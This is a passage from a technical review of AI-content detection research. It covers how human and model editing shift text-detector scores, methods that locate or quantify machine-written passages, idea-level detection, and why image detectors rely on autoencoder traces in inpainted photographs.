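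| AIGC MPU | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Human editing reduced detection more than model editing did in every row. People changed about 70% of the text on average, compared with 60% for GPT-4o and 80% for Llama, so the amount of editing doesn't explain the difference. A person who replaces a machine-chosen word removes some of the evidence, while Llama just substitutes another machine-chosen word. Perrone and Romano likewise found that machine text stays fairly detectable after another pass through the same model.

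The gap might have been wider if the texts had been similar in length. The model-edited versions averaged about 100 tokens and the human-edited ones 184, and shorter texts are usually harder to classify.

The AUROC of Binoculars fell about as much as dilution predicts. If 30% of the machine text survives and the scores follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC should fall from 0.84 to 0.62. The AUROC of log-likelihood fell much less than that, possibly because the method was partly detecting length. The opening words of a text are hard to predict because they have little context, which lowers the average likelihood of short texts. The human answers in *Beemo* were shorter than the edited drafts.

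The editors were trying to improve the drafts, not to hide where they came from. Artemova and colleagues had recommended changing 20–40% of each draft, but the editors reported that this was hard to stick to and that rewriting whole sections often worked better. The editors skipped drafts that needed no changes or far too many, so the results don't cover those drafts.

*Beemo* includes no commercial detectors, and its generators are now old. The newer *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) fills part of this gap with a randomised trial. People with research expertise prepared abstracts for an imaginary conference and earned a bonus if reviewers accepted them. Some were given abstracts by GPT-4o to edit, with or without being told the source. After the edits, Pangram no longer classified as AI 18% of the abstracts from people who didn't know the source, and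 23% of those from people who did. With about 225 abstracts in each group, that difference could easily be chance.

Most of the abstracts remained detectable, probably because most people changed little. The average edit distance in the group that didn't know the source was 245 characters, perhaps a sixth of a typical abstract. The standard deviation was even larger, which suggests that a few people rewrote heavily while many barely touched the text. Edit distance strongly predicted whether Pangram's verdict changed. Hazra and colleagues also say that knowing the source led people to edit more, but the average they report for the informed group is slightly lower, at 211 characters.

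The editor's experience may also matter. Among participants who didn't know the source, those with doctorates changed the GPT-4o abstracts more than the human ones, while those with lower degrees changed the human ones more. A detector may therefore catch inexperienced writers more often than experienced ones who started from the same AI draft.

Human editing is expensive, which is one reason there are few studies of it. For *Triospect* (2026), which presents another detection method, five annotators revised 250 machine texts for about $2,000. At that price, a human-edited collection the size of OpAI-Bench would cost more than $2 million.

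### People editing human drafts

Human editing can also change a detector's score when no model was involved. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) compared 135,389 originals with the versions returned between 2018 and 2025 by editors at Wordvice, a company that edits English documents for non-native speakers. Each pair has the same topic, author and content, so a change in score mostly reflects the editing. Company rules let editors use AI tools to find mechanical errors but not to rewrite.

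Park and colleagues ran 13 open detectors on both versions. The last two columns of the table show the average change in score, on a scale of 0 to 1, for the 20% of documents edited most lightly and the 20% edited most heavily.

| Detector | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged | Score change, lightest editing | Score change, heaviest editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 19.2% | 8.5% | −0.032 | −0.214 |
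| RADAR | 76.0% | 71.3% | −0.014 | −0.058 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 24.9% | 29.5% | +0.025 | +0.055 |
| LastDE+ | 20.1% | 25.9% | +0.027 | +0.037 |

The same editing made documents look more human to MAGE and more machine-made to Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+, which both use token probabilities. Correcting an odd preposition or replacing an unusual phrase with the standard one makes text more predictable, which these two detectors treat as a sign of machine writing. MAGE was instead trained on examples, and its human examples may have contained few of the errors that non-native writers make, in which case corrected prose would resemble them more closely. Both explanations are tentative because Park and colleagues' data show only correlations.

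Heavier editing shifted detector scores more on average, but the amount of editing explained at most 4% of the variation in score changes for any detector, which is too little to predict how a particular manuscript's score would move. Some detectors hardly reacted to editing, such as Binoculars, which flagged 0.1% of documents both before and after.

The absolute flag rates are less reliable than the changes in them. Park and colleagues rescaled the output of many of the detectors and then applied a threshold of 0.5 to all of them, at which the four simplest methods flagged over 99% of human documents. RADAR flagged 76% of the originals in their study but fewer than 1% of the untouched abstracts in OpAI-Bench. The texts differ, but the gap is so wide that the two teams may have set RADAR up differently, so even the direction of its shift is uncertain. Park and colleagues also state that the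 change in false positives doesn't depend on the threshold. This is true of the average change in score, but the number of documents that cross the threshold does depend on where it is set.

About 77% of the pairs date from before 2023, when authors were unlikely to have used a chatbot. The effects were much smaller in later pairs, and MAGE's average shift shrank from −0.130 to −0.031. Perhaps many authors now have a model polish the manuscript before they send it, leaving the editors less to correct. If so, some of the flags on recent originals aren't false positives. One of the three authors works for Wordvice, which has an interest in showing that detectors treat edited writing unfairly, though nothing in the results looks tailored to that conclusion.

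A slightly raised detector score can mean that a model polished the manuscript, that a professional editor corrected it, or that the author writes standard academic English. All three make the wording more regular, and because the detector receives only the final text, it can't measure how far the score has moved from an earlier draft. Lowering the decision threshold to catch light AI editing would therefore also flag more documents that only people had edited. With a detector like MAGE, human polishing instead lowers the score, which could hide machine-written passages elsewhere in the document.

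It is less clear whether commercial detectors mistake polished writing for machine writing. Karr and colleagues found that abstracts with a larger share of academic vocabulary tended to get higher scores from Pangram and GPTZero (rank correlations of 0.35 and 0.32). But judging by the sample sizes, they pooled the originals with three machine-made versions of each. If the models added academic words, the correlation would appear even with a detector that did not use vocabulary and identified machine writing by other signs. Neither product flagged any original from 2013–2015, although published abstracts are polished prose.

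A detector trained on AI edits may be able to tell them from human ones. In all 86 sets of essay drafts it tested, *MixDetect* (2026) scored the AI-edited version higher than both the first human draft and the author's own revision. But the test compared versions of the same essay, and a teacher or editor usually has only one version.

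## Methods that locate machine text or measure its extent

A verdict of "AI" doesn't show whether a student pasted in one generated paragraph or had a model polish every sentence. Some newer detectors mark the machine-written passages, estimate how much a model changed the text, or assess whether its ideas came from a person.

Marking passages as human or AI makes sense when the two are interleaved, but less sense when a model has edited the whole text. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) argue that if a model replaces every word of a person's paragraph with a synonym, the content is still the person's, so neither "human" nor "AI" is the right label for any single sentence. Three of the paper's four authors work for Pangram.

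### Finding the machine-written passages

The older way to locate machine text is to cut the text wherever the author seems to change, then classify each segment. Zeng and colleagues tested this on CoAuthor, a collection of 1,445 essays that 63 people wrote with a GPT-3 assistant. The writers could request a sentence and then accept, edit or reject it. One program they tested, TriBERT, compares the text on either side of each possible boundary and cuts where the difference is greatest. A classifier then labels each sentence, and each segment gets the label most of its sentences received.

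Taking a majority vote of the sentence labels in a segment helps when segments are long. If a classifier labels 70% of sentences correctly and its errors are independent, the majority label for a five-sentence segment is right 84% of the time. Voting can't help when the person and the model alternate sentence by sentence, because each segment has only one sentence. Every missed boundary also causes at least one error, because a human sentence and a machine sentence get the same label.

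Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend cutting the text into segments only if the segments are long on average, and otherwise labelling each sentence separately. This requires estimating the average length first, and labelling single sentences is still difficult because short passages contain few signs of style. The people who wrote the texts had also picked the machine suggestions they liked and edited some of them, which made the machine sentences harder to recognise.

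A neural network can also label every word directly. Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HACo-Det* by having four models paraphrase passages in 11,200 news articles, stories, scientific papers and Wikipedia articles. The average text had about 3,900 words and four paraphrased passages, which made up 36% of it. The researchers counted a word in a paraphrased passage as machine-made unless it also appeared in the original passage.

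The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the human and machine classes. Random labels score 0.43 on words and 0.50 on sentences. The last column shows the average gap between each detector's estimate of the machine share and the true share.

| Detector | Words, F1 | Sentences, F1 | Error in machine share, from word labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.8 points |
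| SeqXGPT | 0.51 | 0.67 | 10.0 points |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.50 | 0.53 | 12.7 points |
| Log-probability | 0.48 | 0.44 | 10.9 points |

The methods based on token probabilities were close to useless here, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.51 on words, as one would expect if a single word carries almost no evidence. Log-probability still estimated the machine share about as well as SeqXGPT did. A program can get the share roughly right without finding any machine words, for instance by always guessing near the average, so an accurate percentage doesn't prove that it highlighted the right words.

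DeBERTa, a general-purpose language model that Su and colleagues fine-tuned on these texts, did far better. Some of its errors in labeling words were unavoidable. If a paraphrase contains the word "however", the correct label depends on whether the original passage also contained it, and nobody can tell that from the finished text.

The network also performed well when it was tested on genres or language models that were not in its training data. Its word-level F1 was between 0.78 and 0.83 across genres and between 0.77 and 0.85 across language models. But it transferred poorly between this collection and SeqXGPT-Bench, which mixes human and machine text differently. A new kind of revision seems to be a bigger problem for it than a new genre or language model.

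### Accurate word labels and missed passages

A detector can label nearly every word correctly and still miss most of the machine passages. In *DAMASHA*, Teja, Krishna and colleagues (2025) collected 95,859 mixed texts and made six altered copies of each, with changes such as misspellings, invisible characters and swapped capitals. Their best detector combines two language models with measures of style, such as perplexity and punctuation density. A final layer then looks for the most plausible sequence of labels, so each word's label also depends on its neighbours.

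This detector labelled 98.3% of tokens correctly. To find out how many whole passages it had located, Teja and colleagues compared each true machine passage with the predicted ones:

overlap = tokens in both passages / tokens in either passage

A true passage counts as found if its overlap with some predicted passage reaches a chosen minimum.

| Detector | Passages found, overlap of at least 0.3 | Overlap of at least 0.9 |
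|---|---|---|
| DAMASHA's best detector | 45.7% | 37.2% |
| SeqXGPT | 31.5% | 15.0% |
| Binoculars | 28.5% | 2.2% |
| GPTZero | 22.3% | 0.8% |

Even by the loose standard, the best detector missed more than half of the machine passages. Its result fell only a little under the strict standard, so it located most of the passages it found almost exactly. The ones it missed were probably very short, or so close together that it merged them, since missing many long passages would have lowered its accuracy on tokens. Only 41% of the passages it marked matched a real machine passage by the loose standard, so a teacher shouldn't treat a highlighted passage as established machine text.

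The detector did only slightly worse on texts from a generator it had not been trained on. When Teja and colleagues left one model's texts out of the training data and tested on them, it found between 40% and 44% of the passages. Its performance fell more when the alterations differed from those in training. After training only on texts that combined all the alterations, it found 33% of the passages in texts with a single kind.

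### Naming the kind of collaboration

A detector can also classify a whole document by how it came about. PAN, a yearly series of competitions in text analysis, set this task in 2025. Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, list the six classes:

- a person wrote the text;
- a person wrote it and a model polished it;
- a person began it and a model continued it;
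- a person and a model each wrote some of the parts;
- a model wrote it and a person edited it;
- a model wrote it and a machine then disguised it as human writing.

The best of the 21 competing detectors reached an F1 of 0.65, compared with 0.48 for the organisers' best baseline. In the same year's competition on separating human from AI-generated text, the best detector had a mean score of 0.99, even though the test included disguised text. The measures differ somewhat, but not enough to explain the gap. Some confusion between the six classes is inevitable, because a machine draft belongs to another class once a person changes three words of it, even though the text is practically the same.

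He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DETree*, use 1,204 much finer categories, such as "human text polished by Gemini 1.5". They trained a network to place texts from the same category close together and measured how similar the categories were on average. They then arranged similar categories on neighbouring branches of a tree and retrained the network so that the distances between texts matched the tree. A new text gets its label from the stored examples nearest to it.

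He and colleagues tried putting hybrid texts on the AI side of the tree, on the human side, and on a branch of their own, and got the best results with the AI side. They conclude that once a model is involved, even minimally, its traces tend to dominate the human ones. This seems to contradict the results of Shan and colleagues, whose classifier mistook edited text for human text much more often than for generated text.

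The experiment with the three trees is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. On four standard collections, which consist mostly of unmixed text, the best tree had an average F1 of 97.8, against 97.5 and 96.0 for the other two. On HART, which does contain hybrids, two of the trees tied at an AUROC of 0.998 for detecting any AI involvement.

The two findings are also compatible because the methods measure different things. DETree is trained to distinguish between editing models, so it should learn the vocabulary typical of each model, which Shan and colleagues' style features exclude. The amount of editing also matters. The hybrid texts in DETree's training data came from automatic paraphrasing, extending, polishing and translating, which often replace much of the wording.

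DETree reached an AUROC of about 0.99 on two unfamiliar collections but did less well on Beemo, the collection of machine drafts that people and models had edited. On the unedited machine drafts, it scored 0.82 and Binoculars scored 0.84. On drafts that Llama had edited, it scored 0.87 and Binoculars scored 0.80. Adding ten labelled examples of each kind of text from Beemo raised DETree's score on the Llama edits to 0.95 but left its score on the unedited drafts at 0.82. A teacher with one suspicious essay usually has no such examples, though a university could collect them.

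### Scoring how much a model changed

If a model has gone over the whole text, the amount of change may be more useful than a list of passages. Thai and colleagues built EditLens to estimate it:

1. They collected human reviews, stories, web articles and news from before ChatGPT.
2. They had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash edit these texts, using a pool of 303 instructions, and write AI-generated counterparts.
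3. They measured how far each edited text was from its original. One measure turns both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and takes one minus the cosine similarity between the lists. Another counts the phrases in the edited text that have no close equivalent in the original.
4. They trained a language model to predict this distance from the edited text alone.
5. They chose two cut-offs, which divide the scores into human, edited and generated. For the smaller version that Shan and colleagues tested, scores below 0.16 mean human and scores above 0.63 mean generated.

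The distance only roughly matches what people mean by heavy editing. Three annotators compared 100 pairs of edits and chose the more heavily edited text in each pair. Their agreement with each other and with the distance measures was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was around 0.5 when "tie" counted as an answer.

The fourth step also limits what the score can tell its user. The best possible prediction for a finished text y is

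f(y) = E[Δ(X, y) | Y = y]

where X is the unknown original, Δ is the distance between the two texts, and E is the average over all the originals that could have led to y. Identical paragraphs therefore get the same score, even if one writer worked unaided and another had a model correct a rough draft. EditLens estimates how much editing usually lies behind a text like this one, and any particular text may have had more or less.

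The estimate works well on average. On a collection of texts that models had polished to different degrees, its correlation with the edit distance was 0.80. The EditLens scores rose gradually with the amount of polishing, while Pangram's ordinary detector gave most of the same texts a score near 0 or 1.

EditLens also sorted texts into human, edited and generated better than the commercial products, with a macro-F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.73 for GPTZero and 0.70 for Pangram. Most of the gap came from edited texts, where EditLens had an F1 of 0.87, GPTZero 0.51 and Pangram 0.43. The test favours EditLens because its training data came from the same sources and editing models as the test texts. Thai and colleagues also had to fit two thresholds to turn Pangram's two-way score into three classes.

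### How widely and how intensely

A single score can't distinguish a text with small changes throughout from one with a few rewritten sentences. *MixDetect* therefore presents a detector that predicts, for each word, how likely it is that a model edited it and how large the edit was.

The training labels come from lining up each edited text with its original. A word that survived gets the label q = 0. A replaced or inserted word gets q = 1 and an intensity μ. For a replaced word, μ is one minus the similarity in meaning between the new word and the old one, and for an inserted word it is 1. The scope Q of the editing is the average of q over all words, and the intensity M is the average of μ over the edited words. The overall amount of editing is

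S = Q × M

If a model changes 80% of the words with an average intensity of 0.25, S is 0.2. If it leaves the original text unchanged and inserts new sentences that make up 20% of the final text, S is also 0.2, but Q and M distinguish the two cases.

Deleted words don't appear in the finished text, so they get no label. If a model shortens a text only by cutting words, the true S is zero, however much the cuts change the argument. The phrase-matching measure in EditLens also ignores deletions. An institution that cares about such cuts needs the earlier draft.

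MixDetect separated edited from unedited words with an AUROC of 0.885. Its average precision, which measures how well it ranks edited words above unedited ones, was 0.84 when all the words in the test were ranked together but 0.68 when words were ranked within a single text. The higher average precision therefore probably comes partly from recognising which texts were edited, which is easier than finding the edited words inside one.

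The estimates of scope are more reliable than those of intensity. For whole texts, the correlation with the true values was 0.88 for scope and 0.64 for intensity. For the intensity of a single replaced word, it was only 0.38. The "Make it more detailed" option in the writing tool Grammarly should increase scope the most, and MixDetect's estimates matched this expectation. The "Paraphrase it" option had a relatively large effect on intensity.

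The next table shows how well MixDetect and two sizes of EditLens sort unfamiliar material into human, edited and generated text, measured by macro-F1. The unfamiliar kind of text was Enron email, and the unfamiliar model came from the Llama family.

| Detector | Familiar material | Unfamiliar kind of text | Unfamiliar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens, 24 billion parameters | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
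| EditLens, small RoBERTa version | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| MixDetect | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The MixDetect paper compares its detector only with the small version of EditLens, which makes the detector's advantage on the emails look large. It has practically no advantage there over the full-size version. The small version scored almost as well as the large one on familiar text but dropped on the emails, so picking a free detector by its headline score is risky.

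None of these figures was measured at a fixed false-positive rate. At a 1% rate, the version of EditLens that Shan and colleagues tested missed about a quarter of the edited texts.

### Whether the scores respond to models or to any editing

Both detectors were trained mainly on human texts that a model had edited once. If the scores measure a model's contribution, they should fall when a person revises machine text and stay the same when a person revises human text. The table shows the average change in score. The MixDetect figures are for a version trained only on human and edited texts.

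| Who edited what | EditLens | MixDetect |
|---|---|---|
| Model edited human text | +0.38 | +0.58 |
| Model edited AI text | −0.05 | +0.06 to +0.16 |
| Editors revised AI text (Beemo) | −0.33 | −0.07 |
| Professional writers revised AI text (LAMP) | – | −0.19 |
| People revised human text | – | 0.00 |

Human revision of AI text lowered both scores on average. EditLens scores fell for 89% of the Beemo texts, but MixDetect scores fell for only 67%. For the remaining third, MixDetect scores stayed the same or rose, so the person's work would have registered as no change or as more machine editing. On LAMP, a collection of machine-written paragraphs that professional writers had improved, the score fell for 97% of the texts.

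LAMP also marks which parts the writers changed. MixDetect's scores fell by 0.31 in those parts and by 0.11 in the parts the writers did not change. A word's score therefore depends on the words around it, so a person can make untouched machine text look more human by rewriting the sentence next to it.

When a model edits AI text again, MixDetect's score rises, while the EditLens score barely changes. A measure of the machine share should stay the same, because this text had no human draft. The MixDetect paper, however, treats the rise as correct because more editing has taken place. The rise may come partly from the older models that generated Beemo's text. If MixDetect doesn't fully recognise their style as machine-written, a rewrite by GPT-4o or a larger Llama model makes the text look more like MixDetect's training examples.

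When people revised human-written essays, the MixDetect average barely changed, from 0.01087 to 0.01089. Versions of the same essays edited by a model averaged 0.594. Because this gap is so wide, a fixed threshold would probably also sort most individual essays correctly, so a teacher might not need the earlier draft for comparison.

That result is less reassuring for light polishing. MixDetect scores averaged only 0.085 for the mildest polish and 0.317 for the strongest on the collection of texts polished to different degrees, so the models must have changed the essays a great deal. The human revisions were made by essay writers. A professional copy-editor's corrections would be a harder test, because such corrections shifted the scores of several detectors in Park and colleagues' study.

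### Separating the ideas from the prose

All these methods analyze wording, but many rules allow help from a model with wording and forbid only borrowed ideas. *IDEALENS* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller in the *Wall Street Journal*. Pangram labelled it entirely AI-generated, and Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI". The opinion editor defended the piece by saying that the argument was Druckenmiller's own.

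Nobody has a large collection of texts with verified labels for who came up with the ideas. Rajendhran and colleagues got around this by changing what the detector receives:

1. They took a million English web documents of at least 500 words that Pangram had labelled wholly human or wholly AI, and assumed that the ideas and the prose usually had the same source.
2. They had Gemini models reduce each document to an outline. Each item in it names the role of a passage, such as "evaluation", and briefly describes the content.
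3. They had a model paraphrase the outlines, so that little of the original wording survived.
4. They trained a network, IdeaLens, to predict Pangram's label from the paraphrased outline.

As a control, the researchers trained ProseLens, which also appeared in Desai and colleagues' comparison, on the full text of the same documents, with the same labels. Any difference between the two detectors must come from the outlines. The researchers work at the University of Maryland, Google DeepMind and Simon Fraser University, but the project has ties to Pangram, which supplied the labels and some research credits.

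The table shows how often each detector returned "AI" for the four combinations of ideas and prose.

| Ideas | Prose | IdeaLens | ProseLens | Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| AI | AI | 91.1% | 98.9% | 97.3% |
| Human | AI | 5.3% | 49.3% | 56.2% |
| AI | Human | 68.0% | 0% | 8.0% |

Under a rule about ideas, IdeaLens wrongly flags 5.3% of the texts in which a model reworded a person's ideas, and it misses about a third of the texts in which a person wrote up a model's ideas. Pangram and ProseLens judge who wrote the prose, so they aren't malfunctioning in the last two rows, but neither suits a rule about ideas. Of the abstracts in Karr and colleagues' study that a model had written from a human abstract, IdeaLens flagged 8.2% and Pangram flagged 96.4%.

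The last row is based on only 50 short stories, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anything from 54% to 79%. Rajendhran and colleagues had 17 computer science students and faculty members write the stories from outlines of AI-generated ones, without seeing the originals. Of the 16 stories that IdeaLens missed, 12 had fantasy or speculative elements, and the writers had generally added events or details of their own. Some of these misses may be reasonable, because a story that combines a machine's outline with a person's inventions has mixed ideas, and IdeaLens has no class for that.

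Another experiment varied how much a person contributed. GPT-5.6 models wrote documents from prompts that ranged from a bare topic to a full outline of a human-written document. IdeaLens flagged 94.9% of the documents written from a bare topic and 6.8% of those written from a full outline. When the outlines came from AI documents instead, it flagged more than 96% at every level of detail, so the length of the prompt doesn't explain the drop. With human outlines, the rate fell most when the prompts began to describe the content of each passage as well as its role.

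This test favors IdeaLens when the prompts are detailed. The most detailed prompt gave the model an outline of the type IdeaLens uses as input, with an instruction to add nothing. IdeaLens then worked from an outline of the generated text, which should closely match the human outline. A real user who types three rough sentences leaves the model much more to fill in.

IdeaLens seems to rely on how specific and qualified the ideas are. An analysis of 90,000 outline items found that it gave higher AI scores to details that could apply to any similar subject, numbers without the context needed to check them, and claims that went beyond their evidence. It gave lower scores to items that cited sources a reader could look up or admitted drawbacks. The features that raise the score are reasonable signs that a model wrote from a prompt with little detail, but they don't show who had the idea. IdeaLens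 also gave a 98.3% probability that the ideas in Druckenmiller's piece were AI-generated, but Rajendhran and colleagues caution that this is not direct evidence of how the piece was produced.

The outlines also work well for other languages. IdeaLens was trained only on English, but foreign texts can also be outlined in English. Across 24 languages, it flagged 95.3% of documents that a model wrote when given only a topic, and 0.1% of human-written ones.

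New generators are a bigger problem for IdeaLens, which caught between 51% and 79% of stories from four models released after its training data ended, compared with 97% for older models. Pangram's results didn't drop on these stories. The outlines also add some randomness to IdeaLens's verdicts. When the researchers extracted five outlines from each document, the verdict stayed the same for 94% of randomly chosen documents but only about half of those near the threshold.

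A frontier model with a plain prompt may work at least as well as IdeaLens. In Desai and colleagues' tests, the three best models had lower error rates than IdeaLens on both human ideas in AI prose and wholly AI texts, although the two collections only partly overlap.

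## Photographs with one generated region

When a model fills in one part of a photograph, the machine-made pixels form a single block, often a small one, and everything around them came from a camera. Several detectors that judge the whole picture still classify such photographs with more than 90% accuracy, although text detectors struggle when a model wrote only a few sentences. The image detectors rely largely on a trace that the editing process leaves across the whole photograph, including the parts that nobody asked the model to change.

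### Why inpainting changes the whole picture

Inpainting starts with a mask, a map that marks the region to replace. Most current tools then work roughly like this:

1. An encoder compresses the photograph. Stable Diffusion 1.4, for example, reduces a picture of 512 × 512 pixels from 786,432 colour values to 16,384 numbers.
2. The program puts random noise in the masked part of the compressed version.
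3. The model removes the noise step by step, guided by the prompt and the surroundings, while the program holds the rest of the compressed version close to the original.
4. A decoder rebuilds the full picture from the compressed version.

The autoencoder's two halves, the encoder and decoder, alter the surroundings even if the third step doesn't, because the decoder can't recover everything the encoder discarded.

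Fine sensor noise is the main loss. Developers train autoencoders partly to keep the average squared error small, and the reconstruction x̃ that does this best is the average of all the photographs x that share the same compressed version z. The noise differs randomly between those photographs, so it mostly cancels out. In symbols,

Var(x) = Var(E[x | z]) + E[Var(x | z)]

The rebuilt picture keeps only the first term on the right, but most of the noise is in the second, so the picture is slightly too smooth at the finest scale.

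Nebioglu and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is an idealisation, because developers also train autoencoders on other measures of quality. Decoders also add a faint grid-like pattern, which the argument doesn't predict. But the measurements leave little doubt that the trace comes from the autoencoder. Passing photographs through it without editing them reproduced 97% of the change that inpainting causes in the frequency spectrum of the background. In standard inpainted pictures, 43% of the total change in pixel values lay outside the edited region.

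### Restoring the original background

To find out whether detectors respond to the generated region or to this trace, Nebioglu and colleagues devised a diagnostic called Inpainting Exchange. It combines two versions of the same picture:

restored image = M × inpainted image + (1 − M) × original photograph

Here M is 1 inside the edited region and 0 outside it. The generated content stays the same, but the background is again from the original photograph. A detector that recognises generated content should flag the restored image about as often as the standard one.

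The benchmark has 30,000 matched triplets, each with a real photograph, a standard inpainted version and a restored version. The photographs show faces, streets, indoor scenes and many other subjects. Three diffusion models did the inpainting. The median edited region covers about 4% of the image, and 76% of the regions cover at most 20%. All versions went through the same JPEG saving step, so a detector can't tell them apart by file format.

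The table shows results for seven of the 16 systems. Corvi2023 looks for low-level pixel traces, and C2P-CLIP and UnivFD use features from the vision model CLIP. The developers of DDA and B-Free tried to remove misleading differences between the real and generated images in their training data. Hive and Sightengine are commercial services, which the researchers tested on 1,000 images each.

| Detector | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, restored | Edited images flagged, standard | Edited images flagged, restored |
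|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corvi2023 | 94.2% | 55.4% | 89.0% | 11.4% |
| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% | 97.9% | 19.5% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% | 97.5% | 64.9% |
| C2P-CLIP | 69.6% | 56.2% | 66.0% | 38.1% |
| UnivFD | 55.2% | 55.0% | 15.9% | 15.4% |
| Hive | 91.4% | 54.8% | 83.4% | 10.2% |
| Sightengine | 92.6% | 55.5% | 86.2% | 12.0% |

The accuracy figures weight real and edited images equally, so a detector that labels every image "real" scores 50%. The real photographs are the same in both tests, so the entire drop in accuracy comes from missed edits. A user who checks only the images the detector flags wouldn't notice the edits it missed.

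Among the 16 systems, those that did best on standard inpainting also lost the most performance, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a detector that barely worked to begin with, such as UnivFD, had little performance to lose.

### Which pixels the detectors respond to

The restored image differs from the standard one in its background, but it also has a seam where generated pixels meet original ones, and its mix of the two may be new to a detector. To separate the effects of these differences, Nebioglu and colleagues made further versions of the pictures and recorded how often Corvi2023 flagged each kind.

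| Version | Generated content | Background rebuilt by the autoencoder | Seam | Rate of "fake" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | No | No | No | 0.01 |
| Photograph passed through the autoencoder | No | Yes | No | 0.91 |
| Real foreground on an inpainted picture's background | No | Yes | Yes | 0.88 |
| Standard inpainting | Yes | Yes | No | 0.89 |
| Inpainting with the original background restored | Yes | No | Yes | 0.11 |
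| Inpainting by RePaint, which has no autoencoder | Yes | No | No | 0.10 |

The paper mistakenly describes every version as real, which would make a low rate correct in every row. The images in the last three rows contain generated content, so the 0.89 for standard inpainting is a success, and the 0.11 and 0.10 are failures to detect edits.

With that corrected, the table still supports the paper's main claim. Replacing all the generated pixels with real ones lowers the rate by one point if the background has been through the autoencoder. Restoring the original background while keeping the generated pixels lowers it by 78 points. The generated content also has a small effect, since Corvi2023 flags 11% of restored images but only 1% of real photographs.

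Other detectors vary in how much they depend on the background. The paper estimates that the background has 36 to 78 times as much influence as the generated content on Corvi2023, DDA and the two commercial services, but only about twice as much on B-Free and another detector, SPAI. The claim that detectors ignore generated content is therefore nearly true of the first four but exaggerated for B-Free and SPAI.

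Uluirmak and Kurban (2026), in *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement*, found the same dependence in an independent test. Their benchmark, BG-REAL, has 25,624 images made from 2,485 photographs. For each kind of edit, it includes real photographs that went through the same processing without a change of content. B-Free flagged 94% of the photographs whose background had only been through an autoencoder, compared with 35% of untouched ones. (The second figure is so high because the decision threshold was lenient.)

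They also compared these processed photographs with pictures in which a tool had added or removed one object. B-Free's AUROC was 0.113, meaning that in almost nine out of ten pairs it rated the processed photograph as more likely to be fake than the picture with the changed object. This is consistent with B-Free's training on real photographs paired with reconstructions of the same scene, which teaches a network to treat a reconstruction as fake. As with polished text, flagging these photographs is an error if the rule forbids only invented content, but not if it forbids all AI processing.

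### How much evidence remains

Nebioglu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why restored images should be harder to detect. It uses the KL divergence D, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero if they are identical. The divergence between real and edited images splits into two parts:

D(images) = D + E[D(regions, given the background)]

Restoring the original background makes the first part exactly zero, but the second part may grow. In a standard inpainted picture, the region and its surroundings both come from the decoder and have a similar texture. In a restored picture, a smooth generated region sits inside a noisy photograph, and a detector could look for that mismatch.

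The argument therefore assumes that the first part shrinks by more than the second part grows. This is plausible for small regions, because most of the evidence was in the background. It can fail when the mask covers nearly the whole picture, leaving little background to restore. Nebioglu and colleagues report that the assumption holds up to a mask size of about 80%, a range that includes 99% of their benchmark. Their check is approximate, because nobody can compute these divergences exactly for whole images.

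The paper then turns the smaller divergence into a lower ceiling on accuracy, using the formula for the best possible detector and the inequality

accuracy ≤ ½ + √(D/8)

If D is 2 or more, the right-hand side is at least 1 and the inequality rules nothing out. An image has hundreds of thousands of pixel values, so D could easily be that large even after restoration. The argument explains why detection should get harder, but it doesn't predict accuracies near 55% or rule out a much better detector.

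### Whether small regions are simply hard to detect

A sceptic could say that detectors miss the restored images because a region covering 4% of a picture is hard to find. But standard and restored images contain the same generated region, so its size can be held constant. These are the results for B-Free:

| Region's share of the image | Edited images flagged, standard | Edited images flagged, restored |
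|---|---|---|
| 0–5% | 95% | 51% |
| 10–20% | 98% | 65% |
| 20–40% | 99.5% | 90% |
| Over 40% | 100% | 99% |

Among the smallest edits, restoring the background lowers detection by 44 points. Edit size can't explain that drop, but it does explain much of the variation within the last column, where B-Free catches nearly all large edits and only half of the small ones. When the background carries no trace, a small machine-made share weakens the evidence in photographs much as it does in text.

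B-Free does better than chance on restored images with tiny edits. It flags 51% of them, which Nebioglu and colleagues describe as chance, but a detector that was guessing would also flag about half of all real photographs, and B-Free flags only 2–3%. On an equal mix of the two, its accuracy would be about 74%.

Some evidence also suggests that detectors lose a usable signal by judging the whole picture. When the researchers gave one of the CLIP-based detectors only the generated region, it was 87% accurate, compared with 56% on the full restored image. A real user would have to search for the region, though, with the same risk of extra false alarms as in text.

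### Whether the restored images are artificial

Nebioglu and colleagues also tested common editing tools that can preserve the original background themselves. On images from these tools, Corvi2023's accuracy was 57–58% and B-Free's was 82–83%, close to the results on the restored images. The test addresses the objection that a detector's failure on a laboratory composite means little because nobody edits photographs this way.

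Research collections also contain many such pictures. *TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes spliced images, in which the program pastes the generated region into the original photograph, from fully regenerated images, which keep the decoder's version of the whole picture. All 12 collections of inpainted images it lists include spliced images, but only three include fully regenerated ones. An image restored by Inpainting Exchange counts as spliced.

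The seam and the mixture of pixels are also unlikely causes of the misses. Softening the border barely helped the detectors. They labeled images from RePaint "fake" just as rarely, though RePaint edits pixels directly and needs no pasting. However, RePaint is a different generator, and its content may be harder to detect for other reasons.

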